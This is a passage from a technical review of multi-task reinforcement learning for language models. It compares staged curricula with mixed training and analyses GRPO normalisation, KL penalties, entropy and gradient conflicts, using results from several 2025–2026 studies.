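The most convincing gain over joint training is on general questions, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. The gain in writing is too small to mean anything, given that it comes from two categories of the MT-Bench benchmark with ten prompts each. In mathematics, the curriculum did better on most of the benchmarks but worse on AIME 2024 (14.7% against 19.3%), which has only 30 problems.

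A more serious problem with the comparison is that the joint run had a KL penalty (β = 0.02) and the curriculum run had none, so only the jointly trained model was penalized for moving away from the original. That could account for some or all of the 2.3-point difference. A joint run without the penalty would show how much.

Li and colleagues also measured backward transfer on the benchmarks they used for the final results. The value of −11.16, for example, is the difference between the two writing scores in the results table. Using test results to choose the task order gives the curriculum an advantage that joint training doesn't have. The advantage is probably small, because there were only 24 orders to choose from, but a separate validation set would have avoided the problem. The curriculum also needed four single-task training runs before it could begin.

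### How well the forecasts work

The reversed order lets us check the two assumptions behind the scheduler. The forecasts below apply these assumptions to the July figures, with the code column halved.

| Task | Code first, forecast | Code first, measured | Writing first, forecast | Writing first, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 37.7 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Mathematics | 57.0 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
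| General questions | 51.8 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 22.6 |
| Writing | 78.3 | 84.2 | 64.6 | 75.0 |
| Average | 56.2 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 47.1 |

The forecasts correctly ranked the code-first order higher and missed the measured averages by only 1.6 and 3.1 points. They can be far off for individual tasks: when writing came first, the model scored 10 points higher than forecast on writing and 22 points lower on general questions.

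One likely reason is that the matrix describes effects on the untrained model. A model that has just trained on general questions can lose more performance on them during a later mathematics stage than one that never trained on them. The usual definition of backward transfer accounts for this by comparing final performance on a task with performance just after the model learned it, but measuring this requires multi-stage runs.

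The score fell to 22.6%, well below the untrained model's 41.5%, so the later stages did more than erase what the model had learned from the general questions. The test requires an exact match with the full text of the answer. After two more stages on mathematics and code, the model may have known many of the answers but written them in a form that didn't match. If so, the reversed order harmed the model's formatting more than its knowledge, and a more lenient check would show a smaller loss.

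This one score also accounts for most of the difference between the two orders. The chosen order beats its reverse by an average of 10.7 points over the four tasks, but by only 4.4 over the other three, which is still about twice its advantage over joint training. If both staged runs used the same settings, comparing them gives better evidence about order than comparing the chosen order with joint training, because the KL penalty would not differ. But the two orders are opposite extremes, so comparing them can't separate the effect of leaving writing until last from the effect of the order of the three checkable tasks.

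### Mathematics first, then everything

*Reasoning Curriculum* describes a training method from Salesforce AI Research that avoids some of these losses because its second stage mixes subjects. The model trains first on mathematics alone, then on six domains together: mathematics, science and other academic subjects, code, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", where the model predicts what a program will output or which input produced a given output. The idea is that models see a lot of careful mathematical reasoning during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can easily bring out that reasoning in mathematics and then adapt it to other subjects.

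Before reinforcement learning, the Salesforce team fine-tuned each model on 10,000 mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those with the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on correctness, with no bonus for format. A language model compared science answers with a reference answer, and rules or tests checked the other answers.

The researchers then removed parts of the recipe to see how much each one contributed. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks.

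| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training only | 55.06 | 41.94 |
| Worked solutions, then joint training | 57.68 | 46.99 |
| Worked solutions, mathematics, then joint training | 61.29 | 51.45 |

The mathematics-only reinforcement learning stage raised the average score by 3.6 points for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama. Qwen improved on all 16 benchmarks and Llama on 15, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, 1.3 of Llama's 4.5 points came from one logic task, BoxNet, where its score rose from 75.2 to 96.2.

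These results show that the mathematics stage helps, but not that it has to come first. Removing a stage also removes its training steps, so unless the joint stage was lengthened to compensate, the full recipe had more reinforcement learning as well as a different order. A fairer test would use the same number of extra steps to train on the mixture, or on another domain such as code.

Scores in mathematics, science and tables rose at every stage. Scores in code and simulation fell during the mathematics stage, which the researchers interpret as possible overfitting to mathematics, and recovered during joint training. Logic scores stayed near zero until joint training began, but they ended higher than with joint training alone. The earlier stages had apparently made the model better at learning logic puzzles without making it able to solve them. Judging the first stage only by its immediate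 effect on other subjects would therefore miss part of its value. Li and colleagues' matrix has the same limitation, because it records how training on one task changes the score on another but not whether it makes the other task easier to learn.

The recipe developed for Qwen brought almost no gain on Llama. It worked only after the team switched from the base version of Llama to the one already trained to follow instructions, and split the mathematics stage into medium problems followed by hard ones. The Llama result is evidence that some version of a mathematics-first curriculum can help a second model, but it reflects an ordering by difficulty as well as by subject.

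Comparisons with models from other projects are weak evidence about the effect of task order. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on most tasks than the 7-billion-parameter model from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, which was trained on a mixture of six checkable domains. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the Qwen model scored 71.1, while the older model scored 14.4. But the Salesforce team's joint-training run scored 65.9 on the same puzzles, so the base model and the training data explain nearly all of that gap.

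The Salesforce team also used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' reasoning: setting subgoals, going through cases, checking intermediate results and backtracking after an error. Overall, these habits were more frequent after the full curriculum. But nearly every response set subgoals regardless of training, and on some types of task the models without the mathematics stage checked or backtracked about as often while scoring lower. Fine-tuning on worked solutions had probably taught them to imitate the form of careful reasoning. Since every reward in both stages depends on a checkable answer, we can't tell from this experiment whether these habits would also improve answers to open-ended questions.

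## Why task order affects the stability of policy optimisation

Rui and colleagues attribute part of MedCCO's gain to steadier training, and Li and colleagues attribute some of Omni-Thinker's results to changes in the policy's entropy. Both explanations concern what happens during a run, so final benchmark scores can't show whether they are correct. An erratic run can still end with a good score, and a model can lose an earlier skill even when training is smooth.

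### Measuring stability

No single quantity measures stability, so researchers track several. These include the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the parameter change implied by a batch, and drift, which is the KL divergence between the policy and its reference model.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran staged training in both directions. They used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, questions from many subjects and chat prompts, with rewards from a verifier or a reward model.

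| Measure | Sign of trouble | What the three ordering studies report |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Spikes, or one task far above the others | Nothing |
| Entropy | Falls almost to zero, or keeps rising | Li and colleagues give the change after training on each single task |
| Drift | Sudden growth | Nothing |
| Response length | Runaway growth, or very short answers | Yin and colleagues give it for single-stage and mixed runs |
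| Variation between seeds | The same recipe gives very different results | Yin and colleagues ran two seeds of one mixed run |
| Reward | Falls and doesn't recover | Yin and colleagues give benchmark scores during single-stage and mixed runs |

None of the three published a training curve that compares a staged run with a joint one. The curves from Rui and colleagues compare cleaned data with original data, and show that cleaning made training steadier. Their claim that the curriculum stabilises learning therefore rests on final scores.

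Those scores differ by little more than chance might produce. Yin and colleagues compared two seeds, whose scores differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on one. MedCCO beat joint training by between 0.5 and 2.0 points, although this was an average over several benchmarks, which should vary less than a single score.

### The reward-conflict argument

Rui and colleagues argue that mixing right-or-wrong and graded rewards in the same batch makes learning less stable. In their account, a right-or-wrong reward produces sharp gradients because a small change in the answer can move it from 0 to 1. A graded reward, such as word overlap, changes gradually and produces smoother gradients, so a batch that contains both kinds gives an unbalanced update. They reason that training in separate stages avoids the problem because no update mixes the two.

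The claim about sharp gradients doesn't fit GRPO. The optimiser differentiates the probability of each sampled response, not the reward, and multiplies the result by that response's advantage. The update therefore doesn't depend on how smoothly the reward would vary across responses the model didn't generate.

The size of the reward doesn't matter either, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Suppose four responses to a closed-ended question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and four responses to an open-ended question earn 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. The second group has a mean of 0.605 and a standard deviation of about 0.0087, so its advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as the first group's. More generally, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding a small constant such as 0.0001 to the denominator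 makes little difference here, lowering the advantage of 1.73 to 1.71.

The pattern of rewards within a group still affects the size of the advantages somewhat. With MedCCO's groups of ten, the average size is 0.6 if one response is right and 1 if five are. Ten evenly spaced graded scores would fall between these, at 0.87, so right-or-wrong rewards don't consistently produce larger advantages than graded ones.

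The weighting in MedCCO's joint run compensates for the number of questions of each kind but not for the size of their gradients, so one kind could still have produced larger gradients than another. Rui and colleagues did not report gradient norms, which would have shown whether this happened.

So the argument fails as stated, but mixing tasks could still unbalance training for other reasons.

### How GRPO weights questions by success rate

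Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With right-or-wrong rewards, a question's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. From the weights that Mroueh derived for right and wrong answers, the average update for a question, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, is

(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p))

Without the division, the update would be the gradient of p, and every question would have a weight of 1. With it, the weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO therefore gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

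This effect is limited in real groups. A group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer always has a weight between 2 and 3.02. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the scaling for such a group stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared several ways of computing the advantage from right-or-wrong rewards on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per problem, and found that they gave very similar accuracy. On a different task, one alternative improved results on problems with low success rates.

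Graded rewards have no such limit. In the group with scores of 0.62 and 0.60, the division multiplies each difference by 115, compared with 2.3 in the group with one right answer, so a gap of 0.02 between two overlap scores has as much influence as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Small differences in graded scores

Magnifying a small difference is harmless if it reflects quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the sum of a true value f and random noise, so that

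variance of the scores ≈ variance of f + variance of the noise

If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, noise accounts for 80% of the variance. Normalisation makes the advantages as large as in any other group, but they mostly reflect noise.

The paper tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate in creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

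*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and the policy learned to exploit the small differences.

Li, Jiang and colleagues had a run collapse while training models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit, where several people had answered each request. One version of the reward was the share of those people who had named the film. If one of 40 people had named a film and nobody had named the model's other suggestions, that film received as large an advantage as if all 40 had named it. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B, the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But the same reward trained a Qwen model without trouble when the run included a control on response length, so the division alone doesn't explain the collapse.

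MedCCO's overlap score is vulnerable to this problem because it can take many closely spaced values. Omni-Thinker's writing reward is less vulnerable because the judge can only award 0, 0.5 or 1, but a single tie among 15 losses still gets the same advantage as a single win would.

Dropping the division causes a problem for mixed training, because the scale of the reward then matters again. In the example with four responses, the best answer to the closed-ended question would have an advantage of 0.75 and the best answer to the open-ended one 0.015, a fiftyfold difference. The reward conflict that Rui and colleagues describe would then occur. PPO also doesn't divide within groups, which is why Yin and colleagues divided their reward model's scores by 20 before mixing them with rewards from a verifier.

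### Questions that stop contributing

The balance between tasks can also shift as the model improves, even if the mix of questions stays the same. If it answers a closed-ended question correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of groups of ten will be all right and give no signal. Graded scores for long answers hardly ever tie, so open-ended questions keep changing the model. Late in a joint run, most of the update may therefore come from the open-ended questions. This is the opposite of the imbalance that Rui and colleagues suggest, in which closed-ended questions produce the stronger gradients. (Their open-ended answers are so short that ten identical responses are quite possible, which would weaken the effect.)

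Separate stages avoid this problem. In a closed-ended stage, questions the model has mastered only make the updates smaller, and no other task dominates those updates.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found such an imbalance in *Multi-Task GRPO*, even though all the tasks had checkable answers. The share of questions that gave no training signal differed widely among number puzzles, logic puzzles and a pattern-inference task. With ordinary GRPO, the number puzzles dominated training and the other two tasks lagged.

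Discarding groups that give no signal and sampling new questions to replace them can make the imbalance between tasks worse. Suppose half of a batch is mathematics and half is writing, and 60% of the mathematics groups and 5% of the writing groups give no signal. After filtering, mathematics makes up about 30% of the remaining groups. Replacements drawn from the same mixture and filtered in the same way will have the same bias.

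Ramesh and colleagues instead keep sampling until each task has its intended share of useful groups. They also give more weight to tasks with low or stagnant scores. Simply favouring the worst task didn't work, because nearly all the weight went to one task until another became worse. With the sampling and weighting combined, scores on the weakest task were 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups without a signal.

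Another option is to give such groups an artificial signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding invented failures to a group in which every response is right. With eight right answers, one added failure gives each right answer an advantage of 0.33, and eight raise it to 0.97. But the paper found that larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

### The size and direction of gradients

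Responses with equal advantages can still produce different gradients, because the gradient also depends on how strongly a response's probability changes with the parameters, and this differs between tasks.

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on equal shares of code, number puzzles, competition mathematics and financial questions, all with verifiable rewards. The squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a second mixture, made up only of mathematics, the squared norms for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times those for harder problems, which is equivalent to a learning rate about 5.7 times as high.

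The larger gradients did not mean the model was learning more. Code had one of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. Differences in advantages, rewards or length did not explain the imbalance in gradients.

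So an update can be unbalanced even when every task has the same type of reward. With common optimisers, this may still favour separate stages. AdamW, which Li and colleagues used for Omni-Thinker, divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. Small gradients therefore still produce steps of normal size in a stage with only one task, but in a mixture the task with the largest gradients dominates the average and the others get smaller steps. This seems a better argument for stages than the one about sharp rewards, but none of the ordering studies tested it.

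Gradients can also point in opposed directions. If g_a and g_b are the gradients for two tasks, a small joint step of size η changes the expected reward on task a by about

η · (|g_a|² + g_a · g_b)

Suppose g_a has length 1, g_b has length 4, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. The expression in brackets is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the joint step makes the model worse at task a.

This kind of conflict remains when tasks are trained in separate stages. During a stage on task b alone, the change on task a is η · (g_a · g_b), or −2η in the example, with nothing to offset it. The order of the stages only determines which task gets worse. Methods such as Modular Gradient Surgery instead change the conflicting gradients directly.

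Response lengths suggest that training with a verifier and training with a reward model push the model in opposite directions. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the untrained model's median response on AlpacaEval was 668 tokens. Training with a verifier shortened the median to between 434 and 440 tokens, while training on chat prompts with a reward model lengthened it to 729. A mixed run would have to reconcile these effects, although lengths alone don't show that the gradients conflict.

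One mixed run had an early setback. It combined questions from many subjects, scored by a verifier, with chat prompts, scored by a reward model. After five passes through the data, it solved 46.3% of the problems on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. By then, a run with only the verifier questions had reached 81.7%, and a run that combined mathematics with chat under a single reward model had reached 82.3%. The first run recovered to 80.5% by the tenth pass. This fits the idea that mixing types of reward can disrupt training, but it is a single run, and the model may have taken longer to learn the expected response format.

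### Entropy and the order of tasks

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for Omni-Thinker's results. They measured the policy's average entropy per token on each task before and after training on a single task. Training on mathematics or code lowered entropy on all four tasks, and training on creative writing raised it. The change depended mainly on the training task and much less on the task used for measurement.

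They suggest that the model learns something like a change of temperature, a setting that controls how random its sampling is. The sampler divides the model's raw score for each possible token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If training on writing scaled down all the raw scores, it would have the same effect on every task, including those unrelated to writing.

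A small change in temperature can matter a lot in a long response. If each token is a choice between a good option with a probability of 99% and a bad one with 1%, a temperature of 1.2 lowers the good option's probability to about 97.9%. The chance of writing 200 tokens without a bad one then drops from 13% to 1.4%.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues changed the sampling temperature during single-task training. They raised it for general questions, to imitate training after a writing stage, and lowered it for writing, to imitate training after mathematics and code. They tested the resulting models at a temperature of zero, which always selects the most likely token.

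| Trained on | Training temperature | Mathematics | Code | General questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1.0 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| General questions | 1.2 | 54.8 | 26.6 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| Writing | 1.0 | 55.6 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 78.3 |
| Writing | 0.1 | 57.8 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 82.5 |

The drop from 51.4% to 13.9% on general questions is far too large to be measurement error. It shows that a higher training temperature can ruin training on this task, at least in one run. The improvement in writing at a lower temperature is weak evidence because the writing test has only 20 prompts.

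It is less certain that entropy caused the poor result of the reversed order, in which writing came first and the score on general questions ended at 22.6%. Li and colleagues did not show that a writing stage raises entropy as much as a temperature of 1.2 does, and they acknowledge that they never measured the supposed change in temperature directly. Mathematics scores also barely moved in the experiment, although mathematics needs long chains of correct steps. In both the experiment and the reversed order, the damage could also be to the form of the answers.

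Some evidence supports their explanation. If a writing stage only changed the temperature, the most likely token would stay the same, so a skill the model had already learned would suffer little when tested at temperature zero. The stage would do harm mainly by disrupting a later one. In the later version of the paper, two orders that began with general questions ended with scores of 39.0% and 36.3% on them, close to the forecast of 38.8%, which ignores entropy. The forecast was badly wrong for the order that began with writing. We would expect these results if the explanation were right, but a writing stage may make general questions harder to learn for other reasons.

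Measuring the score on general questions immediately after the general-question stage of the reversed order would help identify why accuracy fell. If the score was already low by then, the preceding writing stage is the likely cause, and if it was high, the later mathematics and code stages lowered it. It would also help to repeat the reversed order with a lower sampling temperature during the general-question stage, which should restore most of the lost accuracy if entropy is responsible.

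### Other ways to stabilise training

Several of these problems have remedies that don't depend on task order. If normalisation magnifies noise, a developer can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. For right-or-wrong rewards, this changes little. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared the two on ten combinations of model and dataset with the usual reward for their task, and scaling by group did better in six. With their graded reward, scaling by batch let the model keep improving, but scaling by group did better on a 2-billion-parameter model. Neither choice is clearly safer for mixed training.

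Reducing the noise in the reward itself may be more useful. In the usual method for training on Reddit recommendations, each training example rewards only the films that one person named. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and that 55% of comparisons gave no signal. When they rewarded any film named by at least one person, only 12.4% of comparisons gave no signal, and training reached the usual method's 2,000-step score in 25% to 53% as many steps. The same approach might help with open-ended medical questions that have several good answers but only one reference answer.

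KL penalties restrain drift, but typical ones are weak. Mroueh analysed an idealised version of GRPO in which each round fully optimises the objective. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the success rate on a question then changes from p to

new p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate jumps from 0.20 to 0.75, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 and settles near 0.68. With β = 0.01, MedCCO's setting, it goes almost straight to 1. Real training takes much smaller steps, but the example suggests that such a penalty would do little to hold the policy back. For other values of β and p_ref, the success rate never settles. Mroueh saw similar oscillations on some individual questions when training a small model on school mathematics, so a run can be unstable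 even with only one task and one type of reward.

Rui and colleagues credit the KL penalty with making the curriculum more stable, but it could stabilise a joint run just as well. In a staged run, the penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. During the second stage, a penalty measured against the original model pulls the policy away from what it learned in the first stage, while one measured against the model from the end of the first stage helps preserve it.

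The KL penalty doesn't seem essential for short runs. Yin and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and their staged runs, with only 60 iterations per stage, finished in both orders without a collapse in benchmark scores. The Omni-Thinker results are harder to interpret. The later version of the paper no longer lists a KL penalty for the joint run but reports the same scores for the joint model on code, general questions and writing as the July version, so it is unclear whether Li and colleagues repeated the run without the penalty.

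Another option is strictly on-policy training, which updates the model once on each batch of responses and then samples a new batch. Every response then comes from the current policy, so the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO is always 1. This prevents errors from outdated responses but requires more sampling. Later stages can still overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones, so some developers add on-policy distillation between stages, training the model to imitate an earlier version of itself on its own new responses.

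None of the ordering studies compared a staged run with a joint run that used these remedies. The most informative comparison would keep each task's share of useful groups constant, equalise the size of the tasks' gradients and use the same KL penalty in both runs. If the staged run still did better across several seeds, imbalance in the joint updates could no longer explain its advantage.

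## Experiments that reverse the order or mix the tasks

Rui and colleagues did not run MedCCO's two stages in reverse, and the reversed Omni-Thinker run also changed the order of three checkable tasks. Several experiments from 2026 make simpler comparisons, mostly by training on mathematics and chat in both orders or mixed throughout. Their results conflict on which order is better and on whether mixing does any harm.

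### Varying the questions and the reward separately

Training on mathematics usually uses a verifier and training on chat usually uses a reward model, so comparing the two changes both the prompts and the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation, on 5,000 prompts per run, with the same PPO settings and 15 passes through the data each time. The mathematics prompts are competition problems with an answer key, and the multi-subject prompts are mostly science questions with reference answers. The chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, have no reference answers. The reward model can score all three kinds of prompt because it doesn't need reference answers.

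MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against older versions of GPT-4, as judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
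| Multi-subject | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-subject | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training prompts made little difference to performance in mathematics and code. The chat run came within 0.6 points of the mathematics run with a verifier on MATH500, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics. The same two runs were 31 points apart on AlpacaEval, where both the prompts and the reward mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points when the model trained on mathematics prompts and by 12.7 when it trained on multi-subject prompts. The gain may have been smaller with mathematics prompts because answers to competition problems differ in little besides the final result.

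The similar gains in mathematics may come partly from learning to finish an answer properly. On a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts, the untrained model kept writing until it hit the length limit. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the MATH500 problems to about 20%. However, they count endless repetition and restated problems as reasoning errors. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, gained much less. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8, and training on chat with the reward model raised it to 47.2.

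The gap in chat quality held up in several checks. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the mathematics run with a verifier scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval and the chat run scored 63.6. Runs with two smaller reward models from the same family scored about 54, still far above any run with a verifier. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the gap between the 4B model's mathematics and chat runs shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, but the chat run still scored higher. All of these checks used single-stage runs, so they don't show whether the results on task order would hold up equally well.

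### Mathematics and chat in both orders

Yin and colleagues then combined the tasks, drawing half of the 5,000 prompts in their mixed runs from chat. In their staged runs, each stage was a separate full run, and the verifier scored every checkable question.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
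| Mathematics and chat mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Multi-subject, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then multi-subject | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Judging by the single-stage times, staged training on mathematics and then chat takes about 5.9 hours on eight GPUs, nearly twice the 3.2 hours for a mixed run. The staged models' higher Arena-Hard scores may therefore come from the extra training. A mixed run of the same length would show how much of the difference is due to training time.

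Comparing the two orders with each other is fairer, because both use the same prompts, rewards and number of updates. Training on mathematics first scored 2.8 points (14 problems) higher on MATH500, and training on chat first scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. Neither difference is convincing, because Yin and colleagues trained each staged model only once, and the two seeds of their mixture with a single reward model differed by 2.0 points on MATH500. AlpacaEval scores can also change a lot late in training, as when the chat-only run rose from 45.1 after ten passes through the data to 61.2 after fifteen.

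When multi-subject questions replaced mathematics, training on chat first scored 10.3 points higher on AlpacaEval than training on the questions first, but 2.9 points lower on Arena-Hard. The same judge model scored both benchmarks, so we can't say which order produced the better chat model. The comparison does suggest that the choice of checkable questions matters. A second stage of mathematics lowered the chat model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while a second stage of multi-subject questions left it almost unchanged at 60.4.

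Mixing seems to have done little harm. The mixed run with both kinds of reward scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval, well below the chat-only run, but it had half as much chat training. A separate run on 3,000 chat prompts is a better comparison, because it and the mixed run each sampled about 30,700 chat responses. That separate run scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval and 78.6 on MATH500, so adding mathematics with a verifier did not measurably lower the chat score and may have raised the mathematics score.

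### Forgetting and rigidity

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave their staged and mixed runs the same number of updates. They trained with GRPO for two passes through each dataset, and scored mathematics answers against an answer key and chat responses with the reward model that Yin and colleagues used. The reported mathematics score averages three benchmarks. The chat score averages AlpacaEval, a creative writing test and WildBench, which rates answers to real users' requests from −100 to 100.

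| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed equally | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

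Cai and colleagues describe two ways in which training stages interfere. In forgetting, the model gets worse at the first task during the second stage. When Qwen was trained on chat first, the mathematics stage lowered its chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. In rigidity, the first stage limits what the model can learn in the second. When mathematics came first, the chat stage brought Qwen's chat score only to 38.3, 9.6 points below chat training alone. Each effect lowered the mathematics score by only about one point.

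Cai and colleagues recommend starting with the task that keeps entropy high, because training on chat first worked slightly better for Qwen. Their Llama results contradict this advice. When Llama trained on chat first, its chat score fell from 29.2 to −0.1 during the mathematics stage. When it trained on mathematics first, its chat score reached 31.0, slightly higher than with chat training alone, so there was no sign of rigidity.

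The length of the stages mattered about as much as their order. When Qwen was trained for four passes on chat and then two on mathematics, its final chat score was 47.2, almost the same as after two passes on chat alone. The score fell to 40.3 after two more passes on mathematics.

Some of the apparent forgetting in mathematics is probably a loss of formatting. In preliminary runs, Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers during the mathematics stage, and accuracy then dropped sharply during the chat stage. When they also required the model to put its reasoning and response inside tags in the right order, accuracy kept rising. Formatting may also explain a result with three stages. Qwen scored 59.9 in mathematics after training on chat, mathematics and then instruction following. With the first two stages swapped, it scored 0.9 in mathematics but did better on general knowledge and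 logic (35.3 against 30.4). A model that had lost nearly all its mathematical ability would probably have done worse on those tests too.

Changing the proportions of the mixture didn't remove the interference either. Cai and colleagues tried 10%, 50% and 90% mathematics. The mathematics score rose with the share of mathematics, but even at 90% it stayed below that of the mathematics-only model. The chat score followed no simple pattern.

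The drop in chat performance from equal mixing comes entirely from AlpacaEval, where the mixed Qwen model scored 26.2, compared with 57.2 for the model trained only on chat. The mixed model did slightly better on WildBench (47.1 against 44.7) and about the same on creative writing.

### Removing conflicts between gradients

Cai and colleagues tried to make mixing work better by adapting gradient surgery, an older technique that removes the part of each task's gradient that works against the other task. If g_a · g_b is negative, the method replaces g_a with

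g_a − (g_a · g_b / |g_b|²) · g_b

It changes g_b in the same way and adds the two results. In the earlier example of conflicting gradients, with lengths of 1 and 4, an ordinary joint step changes the expected reward by about −η on task a and +14η on task b. After surgery, the changes are about +0.75η and +12η, so task b improves a little less, but task a improves instead of getting worse.

Modular gradient surgery does this separately for each module of the network, such as the attention weights of one layer. Suppose g_a · g_b is +3 in one module and −2 in another. The total is +1, so surgery on the whole gradient would change nothing. The modular version would correct only the second module. The extra computation took about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours.

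Compared with ordinary mixing, the modular method raised the average over all benchmarks from 25.9 to 30.2 on Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen. On Qwen, about 11 of the 12.6 points gained in chat came from AlpacaEval, where ordinary mixing had done so badly. Surgery on the whole gradient was almost as good, with averages of 30.1 on Llama and 44.2 on Qwen. When instruction following was added as a third task, the modular method beat ordinary mixing by 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen.

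Another group had mixed results with modular surgery. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal shares of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method raised the average over the four domains from 43.0% with plain GRPO to 45.6%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it lowered the average from 35.1% to 32.7%, mainly because code accuracy fell from 21.2% to 8.8%.

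Lin and colleagues argue that comparing gradients at a single point misses some of the interference between tasks. One update may lower a token's probability and the next may raise it again, even if the two tasks' gradients are almost perpendicular. In a small controlled test, the correlation between such reversals and damage to performance was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69). Gradient conflict didn't predict the damage, as its correlations were slightly negative.

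Their own method gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages the model from raising the probability of tokens that the previous step lowered. It averaged 48.2% on the larger model and 37.4% on the smaller one. On the smaller model, a much simpler remedy, plain GRPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), did nearly as well at 37.0%.

### Why the studies disagree

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between five domains trained together, all with verifiable rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base was first fine-tuned on 14 million supervised examples. GRPO was then used to train one model on the mixture and five others, each on a single domain. The table gives one benchmark for each domain.

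| Domain | After fine-tuning | Specialist | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
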